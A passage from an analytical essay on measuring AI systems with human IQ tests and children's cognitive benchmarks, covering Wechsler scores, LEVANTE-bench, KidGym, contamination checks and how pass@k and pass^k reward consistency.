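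This defence seems right, but it hardly needs the IQ. A researcher could tell which of two systems is better by comparing their points. The norms are more useful for comparing subtests, because without them nobody could say whether 2 points on Comprehension was a worse result than 20 on Vocabulary. With them, the team could see that ConceptNet was worse at explanations than at definitions, relative to four-year-olds. Its IQ of 100 doesn't show this difference because it is an average.

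### Language models take the adult test

Language models soon did very well at explanations. For *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024), Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues gave ten models the fourth edition of Wechsler's adult scale, and two clinical psychologists marked the answers. Comprehension, one of ConceptNet's two worst subtests, was among the models' best. Nine of the ten had scaled scores of 17 to 19 on it, and all ten scored 18 or 19 on Information. Similarities, on which ConceptNet had done well, was a relative weakness for most of them, with typical scores of 13 to 15, still well above the human average. The adult test has different questions, so the scores aren't directly comparable with ConceptNet's, but the order of the subtests was roughly reversed.

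The team used the norms for people aged 25 to 29, although a language model has no age, just as ConceptNet had none when it was compared with four-year-olds. Eight of the models had verbal scores between 132 and 145 on the IQ scale, roughly in the top 2 per cent of people or better.

The most peculiar result came from the smallest model, Gemini Nano. Its verbal score of 89 would be unremarkable for a person, but it combined scaled scores of 19 for Information, 4 for Vocabulary and 1 for Similarities. The 19 is the highest score the test gives for general knowledge, and the 1 is normally the lowest it gives for saying how two things are alike. A psychologist who saw those three scores in an adult would look for an explanation rather than conclude that the person was slightly below average. ConceptNet's scores ranged only from 7 to 13, so the unevenness between subtests had got worse.

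The test conditions also favoured the models. In Digit Span, part of the scale's memory section, a person hears a string of digits once and repeats it, sometimes backwards. The models got the digits as text and could refer to them while answering, which is more like letting a person copy them from a sheet of paper. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledged that this sort of change gave the models an advantage on some subtests. Nine of the ten models scored 139 or more for working memory, which can't mean what it would for a person. Some instructions made the test harder for the models. When told to listen, some replied that they were text-based assistants and could not hear, or just that they were listening.

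A chatbot can also score high while answering inconsistently. Klein and Kovacs (2024), in *The performance of ChatGPT and Bing on a computerized adaptive test*, gave two chatbots a vocabulary test in which each question depends on the previous answers. Both did better than about 95 per cent of people. They took the test three times and changed their answers between sessions on 42 per cent of the repeated questions. Sometimes they answered a question correctly in one session and gave an answer that wasn't among the options in another.

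Abdelkarim, Lu and colleagues (2025) found similar unevenness in 18 models on a different set of IQ tests in *Evaluating the Intelligence of large language models*. Petrova (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests* that GPT-4 answered 79 per cent of the verbal questions correctly and 53 per cent of the numerical ones. No model got more than 20 per cent on a section about missing numbers, the type of puzzle the undergraduate program had been good at in 2003. That program could do almost nothing else, yet on some tests it too had an average IQ or better. These models are now well out of date, so their failures at arithmetic don't show what current models can do.

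### When human norms run out

The newest study of this kind, *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026), mostly abandons human norms. It reports Wechsler scores only for models from 2024, because many of those had already reached the top of the verbal scale. For newer models, up to Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, the team built AIQ, a harder set of nine subtests. They report no human scores on it and use an older model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, as the baseline. This avoids treating a model as if it had an age, but the results can't show how the models compare with people.

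The text subtests have little room left to show improvement. In one, the model reads descriptions of several balanced scales loaded with coloured shapes and must work out which shapes would balance another. Gemini 1.5 Flash got 46 per cent of these right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 97 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro also made no mistakes on the four memory subtests, which include strings of up to 1,600 characters. It scored about 80 per cent on two of the three picture subtests, so its profile was still uneven, though much less so than those of earlier models. The researchers expect AIQ will soon be too easy to show further progress.

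Their vocabulary subtest is good evidence for Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's point about difficulty. The team made it harder by choosing mostly rare words, such as "investiture", but the models did about as well on the rarest words as on the most common. Rarity is one of the main things that makes a word hard for people, yet it made no visible difference here, although scores of 96 per cent or more left little room for one. This is also a problem for attempts to give a model an age without using norms. *HumBEL* (2023), which adapts a clinical language exam for language models, has a task in which the model picks the two related words out of four. It labels each question with the age by which people typically know both words. If a model does equally well on words learned at 5 and at 15, these labels can't be used to estimate its level.

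The format of a vocabulary question may matter more than the word being tested. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored at the 9th percentile for vocabulary on the Wechsler test, where it had to write definitions, but got 96 per cent on the AIQ subtest, where it only had to choose the right definition from five. Several things could explain the gap, since the words were different and psychologists marked the written definitions, but neither result would have been a good guide to the other.

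In May 2026, VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* (2026) covered a new website that places current models on the human IQ scale. The site scored several Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, at roughly 112 to 118. In a person, such a score would suggest slightly above-average ability at most things. Gemini Nano's score of 89 and ConceptNet's score of 100 are reasons not to assume the same about a machine.

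## Comparing models with children on picture and action tasks

ConceptNet's verbal IQ score covers only one part of a children's test. Wechsler tests for young children also include tasks such as arranging blocks and drawing symbols, which a text-only system can't do. BrainPlay also has some items of this kind, such as drawing a heart in the air, clapping your hands behind your back or singing part of a song. Mueller and Minsky thought these were among the most revealing questions in the column. A child who tries to clap behind their back learns how far their arms reach, while a language model can only describe the action.

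A system's text answer may not show whether it can see. One BrainPlay question is which letters you can draw using only curved lines. Most children would probably picture the letters, but a language model may have read that C, O and S have no straight lines, so its answer doesn't show that it could pick out those letters on a page.

Researchers have therefore tested AI systems on pictures, videos and simple games, but only some have compared the results with those of children.

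### Toys and vanishing objects

*The Toy Box Problem (and a Preliminary Solution)* (Johnston, 2010) proposes giving a robot a box of toys it has never seen. After playing with them for a while, the robot must predict how they will behave in new situations, and how other toys of a similar shape or material will behave. If someone tips the toys onto the floor, it must put them all back without breaking any of them or itself.

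The problem comes in 16 versions, which combine four settings (from a simulated flat world to the real one) with four levels of toy (from simple solid objects to electronic gadgets). In every version, Johnston's robot gets only camera images, with no labels such as "ball" for the objects in them. For ANALOGY, Evans had typed in descriptions of the drawings.

Johnston tested part of the easiest version, with boxes, balls, bagels and bananas in a flat simulated world. The program already contained the laws of physics and only had to estimate how heavy and how springy each toy was. After one pair of before-and-after images, it could predict later images with about 95 per cent of the pixels correct. That figure may overstate the program's ability, since a prediction gets credit for every pixel of unchanged background. Johnston had not yet programmed the robot to choose actions, so it could not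 tidy up.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, began a larger effort in 2018 called Machine Common Sense. One branch aimed to build systems with the common sense of infants. *Leveraging Developmental Psychology to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence*, by Moore, Oakes and colleagues, describes how a team that included developmental psychologists designed the tests. Babies can't answer questions, so psychologists measure how long they look at things. Babies look longer at an event that seems impossible, such as a ball vanishing in mid-air. The evaluators showed AI systems simulated videos and had them report whether each one was plausible.

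In one task, an object crosses a room by sliding straight across, sliding while getting nearer or further away, or flying in an arc. In half of the clips, the object impossibly vanishes for a moment and reappears further along. Half of the clips have two screens that the object passes behind, and half use an object that was not available for training. Combining these choices gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 kinds of clip. The team made 50 sets of clips, varying details such as wall colour between sets but not within them.

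This design makes it easier to tell why a system fails. A system that does badly only when there are screens probably has trouble keeping track of hidden objects, while one that does badly only on arcs is more likely to have trouble with the movement. On average, the systems were better at recognising possible events when there were no screens, and they handled straight movement better than arcs. All of them were also more likely to call a possible event impossible than to call an impossible event possible. A system with this bias will get many of the impossible clips right without understanding them, so the evaluators included clips in which very little happens, to measure how readily each system rates clips as plausible by default.

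The evaluators also planned tasks in which the system has to act. In one, it sees a reward disappear behind one of two identical screens and has to go to the correct side of the room. Tests of watching and acting can give different results even in people. Infants look longer when a falling object seems to pass through a solid obstacle, but two-year-olds who have to catch a falling object reach for where it would land if the obstacle weren't there. A system that can spot an impossible event in a video may therefore still be unable to find a hidden reward.

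### Six picture tasks and 1,547 children

Moore and colleagues based their tests on published experiments with infants, but a direct comparison requires children's answers to the same items. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) has 309,108 such answers from 1,547 children aged 5 to 12. The children took the tests at school in Colombia (1,020), in a laboratory in Canada (188) or at home in Germany (339).

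The six multiple-choice tasks come from a larger set that psychologists had already checked for reliability. In the vocabulary task, a child matches a word to one of four pictures. The sentence task works the same way with a whole sentence. The mathematics questions range from number recognition to fractions. In matrix reasoning, the child sees a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing and works out which of four options completes the pattern. In mental rotation, the child sees a shape and decides which of two options is the same shape turned round and which is a mirror image. In the theory-of-mind task, the child answers questions about what characters in stories believe or feel.

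The children didn't all get the same questions. To avoid boring or frustrating them, the software chose questions to suit each child's level, which means that the percentage a child got right is misleading. A child who gets half of the fraction questions right may know much more than one who gets nearly all of the number-recognition questions right. Tan and colleagues therefore used a standard statistical model that puts a child's ability, θ, and a question's difficulty, δ, on the same scale. The probability that the child answers correctly is

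P = e^(θ−δ) / (1 + e^(θ−δ))

where e is about 2.718. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50 per cent. When ability is one unit above difficulty, P is 2.718 / 3.718, or 73 per cent, and when it is one unit below, P is 27 per cent. The version the team used also allows for lucky guesses. With four options, this raises the 73 per cent to about 80. After fitting the abilities and difficulties to all the answers, the team could estimate how each child would have done on questions that he or she never saw.

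LEVANTE-bench didn't estimate an ability score (θ) for the models. Each model answered every question at least ten times, with the options in varying order, and its score on a question was the share of attempts it got right. The benchmark therefore doesn't give a model an age or an IQ, so there is no need to choose which children's norms to apply.

Tan and colleagues tested 22 vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images. Nineteen were open models, many of them small, from the Gemma 4, InternVL 3.5, Qwen 3.5, SmolVLM 2 and TinyLLaVA families. The other three were GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Stronger models have come out since, so the results are more useful for identifying which tasks are unusually hard for models than for judging how well the best models do now.

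Larger models were generally more accurate. They did well on vocabulary, sentences and mathematics, and poorly on matrix reasoning. On mental rotation, all the models were roughly at chance. The team tried to raise the rotation scores of several small models with hints about mirror images, step-by-step instructions and other changes to the prompt, but nothing reliably worked. Three models with special training in spatial reasoning scored 59 per cent, where chance is 50 per cent, but a model could get that score by favouring one answer position. The commercial models were limited to about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) per answer, which may have cut short some of their reasoning. Even so, the models did far worse on rotation than on the other tasks.

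### Which questions are hard, and which mistakes people make

In one of three comparisons between the models and children, Tan and colleagues tested whether the same tasks were hard for both. The more accurate models had a pattern of difficulty closer to the children's, but the match was still weaker than the match between two random halves of the children. This was mainly because models did so well on vocabulary and so badly on rotation. With only six tasks, though, one unusual result can change the correlation a lot.

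Within a task, a model that reasons as children do should usually do worse on the questions they find harder. The correlations between question difficulty for children and for models were mostly positive but small, and only slightly higher for larger models. In mathematics, children found multiplication and fractions hardest, while models did worst at counting objects in a picture. Children found flat shapes easier to rotate than solid ones, but models did better with solid shapes.

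Total scores don't show these differences. A child who can't do fractions and a model that can't count pictures may both score 80 per cent in mathematics, but they need different help. A teacher who knew only the totals would expect them to do equally well on the next test. The small correlations also directly support Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's point about difficulty.

Some of the disagreement may have mundane causes. About two-thirds of the children lived in Colombia, while the main results for models come from the English version. Most models apparently guessed on rotation, so they had no real pattern of easy and hard questions to compare. The method also can't produce a correlation when a model makes no mistakes, as happened with GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the mathematics questions in this analysis.

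The last comparison is between the wrong answers that models and children give. If the word is "saddle" and the pictures show a saddle, a horse, a chair and an apple, most children who get it wrong will probably choose the horse. A model that chooses the apple gets the same mark, but its mistake is much stranger. ConceptNet made this sort of mistake when it answered "farm" to a riddle about an animal.

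Tan and colleagues grouped the children by ability and compared each group's distribution of answers with each model's, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, as Cheng and colleagues had done for open questions. In mathematics, sentence understanding and theory of mind, the smallest models were most like the less able children, who were often younger, and larger models were more like the more able children. There was no such pattern in vocabulary or matrix reasoning. For rotation, the divergence was low for nearly every model, but this is weak evidence that they think like children, because there are only two options and a model that guesses will look similar to any group of children who are unsure.

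The measure is also very sensitive to answers that a model never gives. If a tenth of the children choose the horse and the model never does, that one option adds about 2.5 to the divergence, because the team replaced zeros with 10⁻¹². But a model that chooses the horse a tenth of the time on average has about a one in three chance of not choosing it in ten attempts. The results about errors are therefore rougher than those about which questions are hard.

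### A children's test as a set of games

All the LEVANTE tasks end with choosing an option. *Children's Intelligence Tests Pose Challenges for MLLMs?* (Ye, Guan and colleagues, 2026) introduces KidGym, a set of 12 games on a small grid, to test models on tasks that take several steps. The games adapt ideas from the fourth edition of the Wechsler preschool test (WPPSI-IV), the successor to the edition used to test ConceptNet. Wechsler's processing speed, for instance, became "execution", meaning accuracy in following simple instructions, because a model's speed depends largely on its hardware. The other four abilities are memory, learning, planning and perception reasoning (drawing conclusions from what one sees).

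At each step, the model gets a picture of the scene and a list of possible actions, such as picking up a numbered item. It doesn't have to steer a character around the grid. The software places the objects at random, so a model can't have memorised the solutions. Each game has three levels, and each model played 100 rounds at every level, or 3,600 in all. The table gives GPT-5's success rates at the easiest and hardest levels, and the success rate of random choices at the easiest level.

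| Game | What the player does | GPT-5, easiest | GPT-5, hardest | Random, easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Puts items in the baskets named in the instructions | 100% | 92% | 24% |
| Selection | Finds items it saw earlier | 100% | 99% | 25% |
| Sorting | Ranks animals by a made-up rule, such as faster means heavier | 100% | 94% | 50% |
| Maze | Collects keys to reach a diamond | 97% | 11% | 38% |
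| Filling | Finds the missing part of a picture, such as a fish's head | 74% | 41% | 25% |
| Puzzle | Copies an abstract pattern from pieces | 30% | 1% | 25% |
| Placement | Puts an item on the opposite side to the one named | 100% | 88% | 25% |
| Counting | Collects an exact number of items | 36% | 16% | 15% |
| Decode maze | Solves a maze where key and door colours differ | 95% | 24% | 25% |
| Memory maze | Solves a maze after the diamond disappears | 62% | 1% | 5% |
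| Memory decode | Remembers which items go together | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| Memory filling | Does the filling task from memory | 77% | 40% | 25% |

The nine models also included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer versions of all the main ones exist. Despite its name, KidGym has no results from children. Its human comparison group was university students aged 20 to 25, who scored 92 to 100 per cent on every game and level. The results therefore show that models fail at tasks young adults find easy, but they don't show what age of child the models resemble.

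Even at the easiest level of the puzzle, the best score was GPT-5's 30 per cent, hardly above chance. On the filling game, where the pictures show things like animals, o3 reached 83 per cent. Ye and colleagues conclude that models struggle with shapes that have no name. This would fit the idea that models rely on words even when given pictures, although the two games may differ in other ways.

The models did nearly as badly at counting. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 72 per cent at the easiest level, which involves collecting at most three items. In most failures, the model mistook a cluster of two or three items for a single one. Raising the picture resolution from 64 to 96 pixels per square lifted Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 54 to 79 per cent and o3 from 30 to 59. The number of items to collect had not changed, so the gains came from seeing the pictures better. GPT-4o stayed at zero even with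 the sharper pictures.

The three strongest models scored only 30 or 31 out of 100 for planning, on a scale that gives harder levels more weight. That score includes the counting game, so a model loses planning marks when it miscounts pizzas. Leaving the game out would make little difference, raising GPT-5's planning score from 30 to about 33.

The wording of the prompt seems to matter more. In the main test, models had to reply with just a letter. When the prompt also told o3 to write out its reasoning, its success rate on the hardest maze rose from 27 to 73 per cent. Ye and colleagues say the added instruction made no substantial difference to o3, which is true of most of the games but not the mazes. A low planning score from the main test is therefore poor evidence that a model can't plan.

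They also say adding a memory requirement made tasks much harder for every model. Their figures support this for most of the maze results but not for the filling game, where the leading models did about equally well with and without the memory requirement. That isn't surprising, because in the memory games a model gets all the earlier pictures again at each step, much as the models that took Digit Span could look back at the digits.

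### When a low score is the goal

*Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ChildAgentEval, a set of ten web-based tasks modelled on the Wechsler test for older children. It measures whether an agent can imitate a child of a given age, so scoring like a seven-year-old may be the intended result, though it would be a poor result on most tests. The researchers have in mind uses such as tutoring, where an agent that always reasons like an adult might explain things badly.

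When GPT-5.4 was told only what age to act, its score didn't rise with age. It earned 53 per cent of the marks as a seven-year-old, 46 per cent as a thirteen-year-old and 52 per cent as a sixteen-year-old. The team then added detailed limits on vocabulary, memory and reasoning, derived from recordings and writings of real children. With these limits, the score rose steadily with the requested age, from 41 to 50 per cent. The 41 per cent is weak evidence of what GPT-5.4 can do, since it was following instructions to do less.

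GPT-5.4's weakness on visual tasks looks more genuine, because it appeared at every age, with and without the extra limits. When the model was told only to act like a seven-year-old, its results converted to IQ-scale scores of 180 for verbal tasks, 70 for visual reasoning and 131 overall. These figures are very rough, because Shen and colleagues applied norms from the Wechsler test to tasks they had written themselves, but a gap of 110 points is too big for that to explain entirely.

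### Failing to see and failing to reason

A model that gets a picture question wrong may have misread the picture, or it may have read it correctly and drawn the wrong conclusion. The score is the same either way, and people who design reasoning tests tend to assume the reasoning was at fault.

Some tasks need so little reasoning that when models fail them, the obvious explanation is that they misread the picture. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 picture questions that need hardly any language or knowledge, such as following a line through a tangle or finding the matching shadow. Adults got 94 per cent right. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best model tested as of January 2026, got 50 per cent, about 20 points behind a pilot group of six-year-olds. On the tangled lines it got only 13 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for people. Models often lose track of the line where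 it crosses another. Kelly and colleagues likewise found that most wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam* came from errors of visual perception.

Errors of this kind also affect tests that are meant to measure reasoning. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked at puzzles like those in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, unrelated to the set of science questions with the same initials). The solver sees a few examples of a hidden rule and has to apply it to a new picture. Many people think these puzzles test the ability to solve new problems, and are therefore relevant to general intelligence.

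The researchers had a model describe each picture separately, so that the descriptions couldn't give away the rule, and then solve the puzzle with the descriptions to help. Scores rose considerably. A weak model given a strong model's descriptions did almost as well as the strong model working alone. The researchers also read the models' reasoning and traced about 80 per cent of the failures to misperceived pictures.

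That figure probably overstates how much models would gain from seeing better. Wang and colleagues classified each failure by its earliest mistake, so if a model misread the first picture and would also have missed the rule, the failure counts only as a perception error. Describing a picture well can also be part of solving the puzzle, because it involves deciding which features to mention.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, tested both explanations on the same errors. For each question a model had got wrong, they gave it a stronger model's description of the picture. If it then answered correctly, better perception would have been enough to avoid the error. They also gave the weaker model's description to a stronger model. If the stronger model answered correctly, the description had contained enough information and the weaker model had failed to use it. Some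 errors could be fixed either way, so the shares attributed to perception and to reasoning can add up to more than 100 per cent.

The results varied a good deal across four models and 17 benchmarks. MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, is usually treated as a reasoning test, but better descriptions fixed more errors on it than better reasoning did for all four models. On a set of college-level questions, better reasoning generally helped more. On a third benchmark, which of the two helped more depended on the model. So whether perception or reasoning limits performance more depends on both the test and the model.

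Mental rotation seems to involve both. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) includes rotation problems written entirely in text, so there is no picture to misread. Qwen3-VL-32B got 78 per cent of the easy ones right but 61 per cent of the hard ones. Some of the failures may be unfinished answers, and the problems differ from the LEVANTE ones, but at least part of the difficulty remains without a picture.

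In *WOVEN* (2026), a benchmark of questions about simulated scenes, leading models did worse on turning than on sliding movements, and when they got a turn wrong they tended to choose the option that went in the opposite direction. This suggests that they recognised the scene but turned it the wrong way, since a model that couldn't make out the scene at all would have little reason to prefer that option. *Spatial-IQ* (2026) also suggests that rotation is a separate problem from counting. For people and for four of the eight models tested, success on one rotation task correlated more strongly with success on another than with success at counting.

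Poor visual perception is therefore a good explanation for many of the counting failures and a large share of the failures on abstract puzzles, but it doesn't fully explain the trouble with rotation. A fairer test would give both children and models each problem as a picture and as an accurate description. Some problems would be harder for children as descriptions. Wang and colleagues point out that people understand a coloured grid at a glance but find it very difficult when it is written out as rows of numbers.

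## Repeating and rewording the questions

A model can answer a child's question correctly by luck, or because the question and its answer were in its training data. A benchmark that uses each question once, in one wording, doesn't show whether either of these happened.

A language model usually picks each word partly at random from those it calculates to be likely, so it can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Researchers can measure this variation by asking the question several times.

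Repeating a question won't expose a memorised answer, because the model tends to give the same answer every time. Researchers call it contamination when a model's training data contains test items or close copies of them. This can happen without cheating, because benchmark builders publish their questions for others to use, people copy them into papers and forums, and AI companies train models on much of the public web. One check is to compare scores on questions that appear online with scores on the rest. Balepur and colleagues did this for ARC and found a difference of only three points. Another check is to change the question so that the remembered answer becomes wrong.

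### One word that reverses the answer

Davis's two questions about Joe's peanuts work this way, and so does the Winograd Schema Challenge, the test with the trophy and the suitcase. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed it in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test and named it after Terry Winograd, who had published a similar pair of sentences in 1972. Levesque and his co-authors, including Davis, tried to avoid sentences that a program could resolve by counting which words appear together on the web.

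At the first contest, in 2016, the best entry got 58 per cent right, not far above guessing. Two years later, Trinh and Le at Google replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and had language models calculate which complete sentence was more probable. For example, "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy is too big" should be more probable than the same sentence ending in "because the suitcase is too big". This simple method got about 64 per cent right. By 2019, systems built on larger language models and trained further on thousands of similar sentences were getting more than 90 per cent, close to what people score.

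Levesque had expected a machine to need knowledge and reasoning to pass. Davis and several colleagues later reviewed the episode in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, where they accepted that machines had beaten the test, but not that the machines had common sense.

In 2020, OpenAI's researchers found 132 of the schemas in GPT-3's training data, but the model scored only 2.6 points lower on the schemas that their search had not flagged. The scoring method was a bigger problem. Most researchers had been scoring each sentence separately, and guessing gets half of the single sentences right but both sentences in a pair only a quarter of the time. Elazar and colleagues (2021) gave credit only when a model got both sentences right. By that standard, popular language models without special training did no better than chance.

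WinoWhat (2025) paraphrased the questions in the validation set of Winogrande, and every model did worse on the paraphrases. It then looked for the original questions in the models' training data and found that memorisation had made very little difference. So a drop after rewording does not prove contamination. The models may depend on familiar phrasing more generally, or the paraphrases may be clumsier and harder for anyone to read.

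### A see-through bag of popcorn

Psychologists have long used stories like the one about Sally's marble to test whether children understand false beliefs. In another standard story, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before, reads the label, and the child has to say what Sam thinks is inside.

In early 2023 Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, reported that recent GPT models could solve many such problems. Within weeks Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, had tested GPT-3.5 on slightly altered versions. In one, the bag was transparent, so Sam could see the popcorn, but the model still predicted that she would believe the label. It made the same prediction when Sam couldn't read. Ullman tried only a few stories on one model, but they showed that a correct answer to the standard version was poor evidence that the model had followed the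 story.

Kosinski's published 2024 study used a much stricter test. Each of its 40 tasks consisted of eight stories: one with a false belief, three near-copies in which the belief was true, and reversed versions of all four. A model got credit for a task only if it answered correctly on all eight. GPT-3.5 solved 20 per cent of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 75 per cent, which Kosinski compared with the performance of six-year-olds in earlier research. The comparison put GPT-4 at a disadvantage, because those children had not had to get eight stories right in a row.

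It is also unclear what the transparent bag tested. Pi, Jones and colleagues (2024) added clarifying sentences to the story one at a time to see which helped. They concluded that models often missed the ordinary inference that someone who looks at a transparent bag will recognise what is in it. A model that misses this inference about looking can give the wrong answer however well it handles beliefs.

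Models still sometimes answer a more familiar version of a question instead of the one they were asked. In one recent example, the question was whether to walk or drive to a car wash a short distance away. Most models in the original trial recommended walking, which is good advice for most short trips but wrong here because the car has to be at the car wash.

### Trick questions and secret questions

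SimpleBench is a collection of similar questions about space, time and social situations, including deliberate tricks. Its creator originally kept the questions private to prevent contamination. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page, there are 213 questions with six options each, and the standard prompt includes an instruction to pick the most realistic answer. The score is the average over five runs.

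Nine people with no special training averaged 83.7 per cent. OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, scored 41.7 per cent, and Gemini 3 Pro led SimpleBench's leaderboard in November 2025 with 76.4 per cent. Models have since passed the human average. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), which reproduces the leaderboard as of 8 September, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6 per cent, GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 83.6.

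The human average is too imprecise to show whether people or the models did better. Nine people answered 25 questions each, for a total of 225 answers, or about one per question. Even if all the answers were independent, the margin of error would be about five points either way. The models' scores are also averages, so they don't show how consistent the models are. A model that averaged 86.6 per cent over five runs could have answered about 87 per cent of the questions correctly every time and the rest wrong every time, or it could have answered only a third correctly every time and got each of the others wrong once.

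ObviousBench's *Public Dataset* page describes a similar project for even simpler tasks, such as counting characters, spelling, ordering and handling negation. It scores the answer separately from the format, so a correct answer with a few unwanted words around it doesn't count as a failure of understanding. The site is still a draft, and its results table contains only placeholders.

### Two ways to count several attempts

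To report consistency, researchers need a measure other than the average. Kelly and colleagues use two, both calculated from the same data. Suppose a model attempts a question n times and gets it right c times, and k of those attempts are then drawn at random without replacement.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of the k attempts is correct. It became popular through research on models that write code, where a programmer can run several versions and keep the one that works. Pass^k is the probability that all k attempts are correct. It comes from a test of AI agents that serve customers, who each get only one attempt and expect it to be right.

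For pass^k, the chance that the first attempt drawn is correct is c/n. If it is, c − 1 correct attempts remain among n − 1, so the chance for the next one is (c − 1)/(n − 1). Multiplying k such fractions gives

pass^k = (c/n) × ((c − 1)/(n − 1)) × … × ((c − k + 1)/(n − k + 1))

For pass@k, it is easier to calculate the chance that every attempt drawn is wrong, using the n − c wrong attempts in the same way, and subtract it from 1:

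pass@k = 1 − ((n − c)/n) × ((n − c − 1)/(n − 1)) × … × ((n − c − k + 1)/(n − k + 1))

Kelly's team used six attempts per question and set k at 4. If five of the six are correct, pass@1 is 5/6, or 83 per cent. Pass@4 is 100 per cent, because any four of the attempts must include a correct one. Pass^4 is 5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3, or a third.

| Correct out of 6 | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
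| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 93% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Raising 5/6 to the fourth power would be simpler and gives 48 per cent, but that method overestimates the chance on average. For example, a model that is right half the time has a 6 per cent chance of being right four times running. Estimates based on six attempts would average 13 per cent with the simpler method, compared with the correct 6 per cent when drawing without replacement.

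### How Humanity's First Exam chose its questions

Kelly's team at Google both repeated and reworded their questions. They drew up 23 categories of simple skills from social media posts showing new models making elementary mistakes. Then they wrote new questions, which they call seeds, for each category.

A seed had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and a model's failure on it had to look absurd. The team also gave each seed to five models, four times each, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 attempts was wrong. This filter is loose, because even models that were right 99 per cent of the time would get at least one of 20 attempts wrong on 18 per cent of questions.

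For each of the 321 remaining seeds, the team tried to write four variants that each made at least one of seven models answer incorrectly. They failed for six seeds, which left 315 prompt families of one seed and four variants each, or 1,575 prompts in all.

Four people then tried each seed with pen and paper, but no calculator, web search or AI. The team removed 64 families because fewer than three of the four people had solved the seed. It then audited the other 251 and removed 115 more, mainly because of ambiguity, wrong answer keys, grading problems or variants that had changed the task. Finally, it dropped one variant from each remaining family, which left 136 families of four prompts each, or 544 in total.

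The audit removed 46 per cent of the families that had passed the human check. Collecting questions that models get wrong also brings in faulty ones, because a model can be marked wrong on a faulty question for giving a sensible answer.

The variants change more than the wording of a question. In one family, the seed question shows a sentence in coloured letters and asks for the colour of the second letter of every word. The variants use different pictures and ask about the third letters on a neon sign, every vowel in a phrase, and the second consonant of each word on a whiteboard. All four questions require the same skill, but they may not be equally difficult.

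More than half of the prompts include an image. Only four of the 136 families belong to the category for common sense and physical reasoning, and another five test cause and effect or implied meaning. The rest mostly require skills like counting, reading text in pictures, following arrows or rearranging letters. A BrainPlay reader could do many of these tasks, but hardly any resemble the question about keys and locks.

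The team published 112 of the prompts and kept 432 private to limit contamination. This gives only limited protection, because researchers have to send the private prompts to a company to test its models. Google also makes several of the models in the comparison and supplied the model used as the judge, though OpenAI's models took the top two places.

### One failure in sixteen

The strictest score in *Humanity's First Exam* is family pass^4. It is the product of the pass^4 scores for the four prompts in a family, which gives the chance that all 16 attempts succeed. A model that gets three prompts right every time and the fourth right five times out of six scores 33 per cent for that family.

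Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five were right on 96 to 98 per cent of single attempts, but their average family pass^4 was 85.8 per cent. The table shows some results at each model's highest reasoning setting.

| Model | One attempt | Four out of four on a prompt | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
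| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The researchers present these results as evidence that models have the ability but use it unreliably. They treat family pass@4 as a measure of what a model can do, and nearly every model scored close to 100 per cent on it. But a model needs only one success in 16 attempts across four different prompts to pass. A model that always solves three of the prompts and never solves the fourth gets full marks, even though it may be unable to solve the fourth.

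If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had fallen at random, for example, it would have had a 70 per cent chance of getting 16 attempts right in a row. It did much better than that because it fails about a dozen of the 544 prompts nearly every time and passes the others nearly every time. Asking it again therefore reveals almost nothing. Repetition matters more for weaker models. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed six times out of six, and the other half from prompts it sometimes got right.

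Different models also tend to fail the same prompt. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and it accounted for 78 of the family's 89 failed attempts. That variant is probably harder for models than the other three. It may also be harder for people, but they tried only the seed questions.

A model can also give the same wrong answer every time. *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), from Elorian, a company that builds visual AI, includes a photograph of library shelves with a question about whether two more white books would fit. They would fit in the existing gaps, but Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash all said they wouldn't, three times out of three. Elorian presumably chose its published examples for effect, so they don't show how common such consistent errors are.

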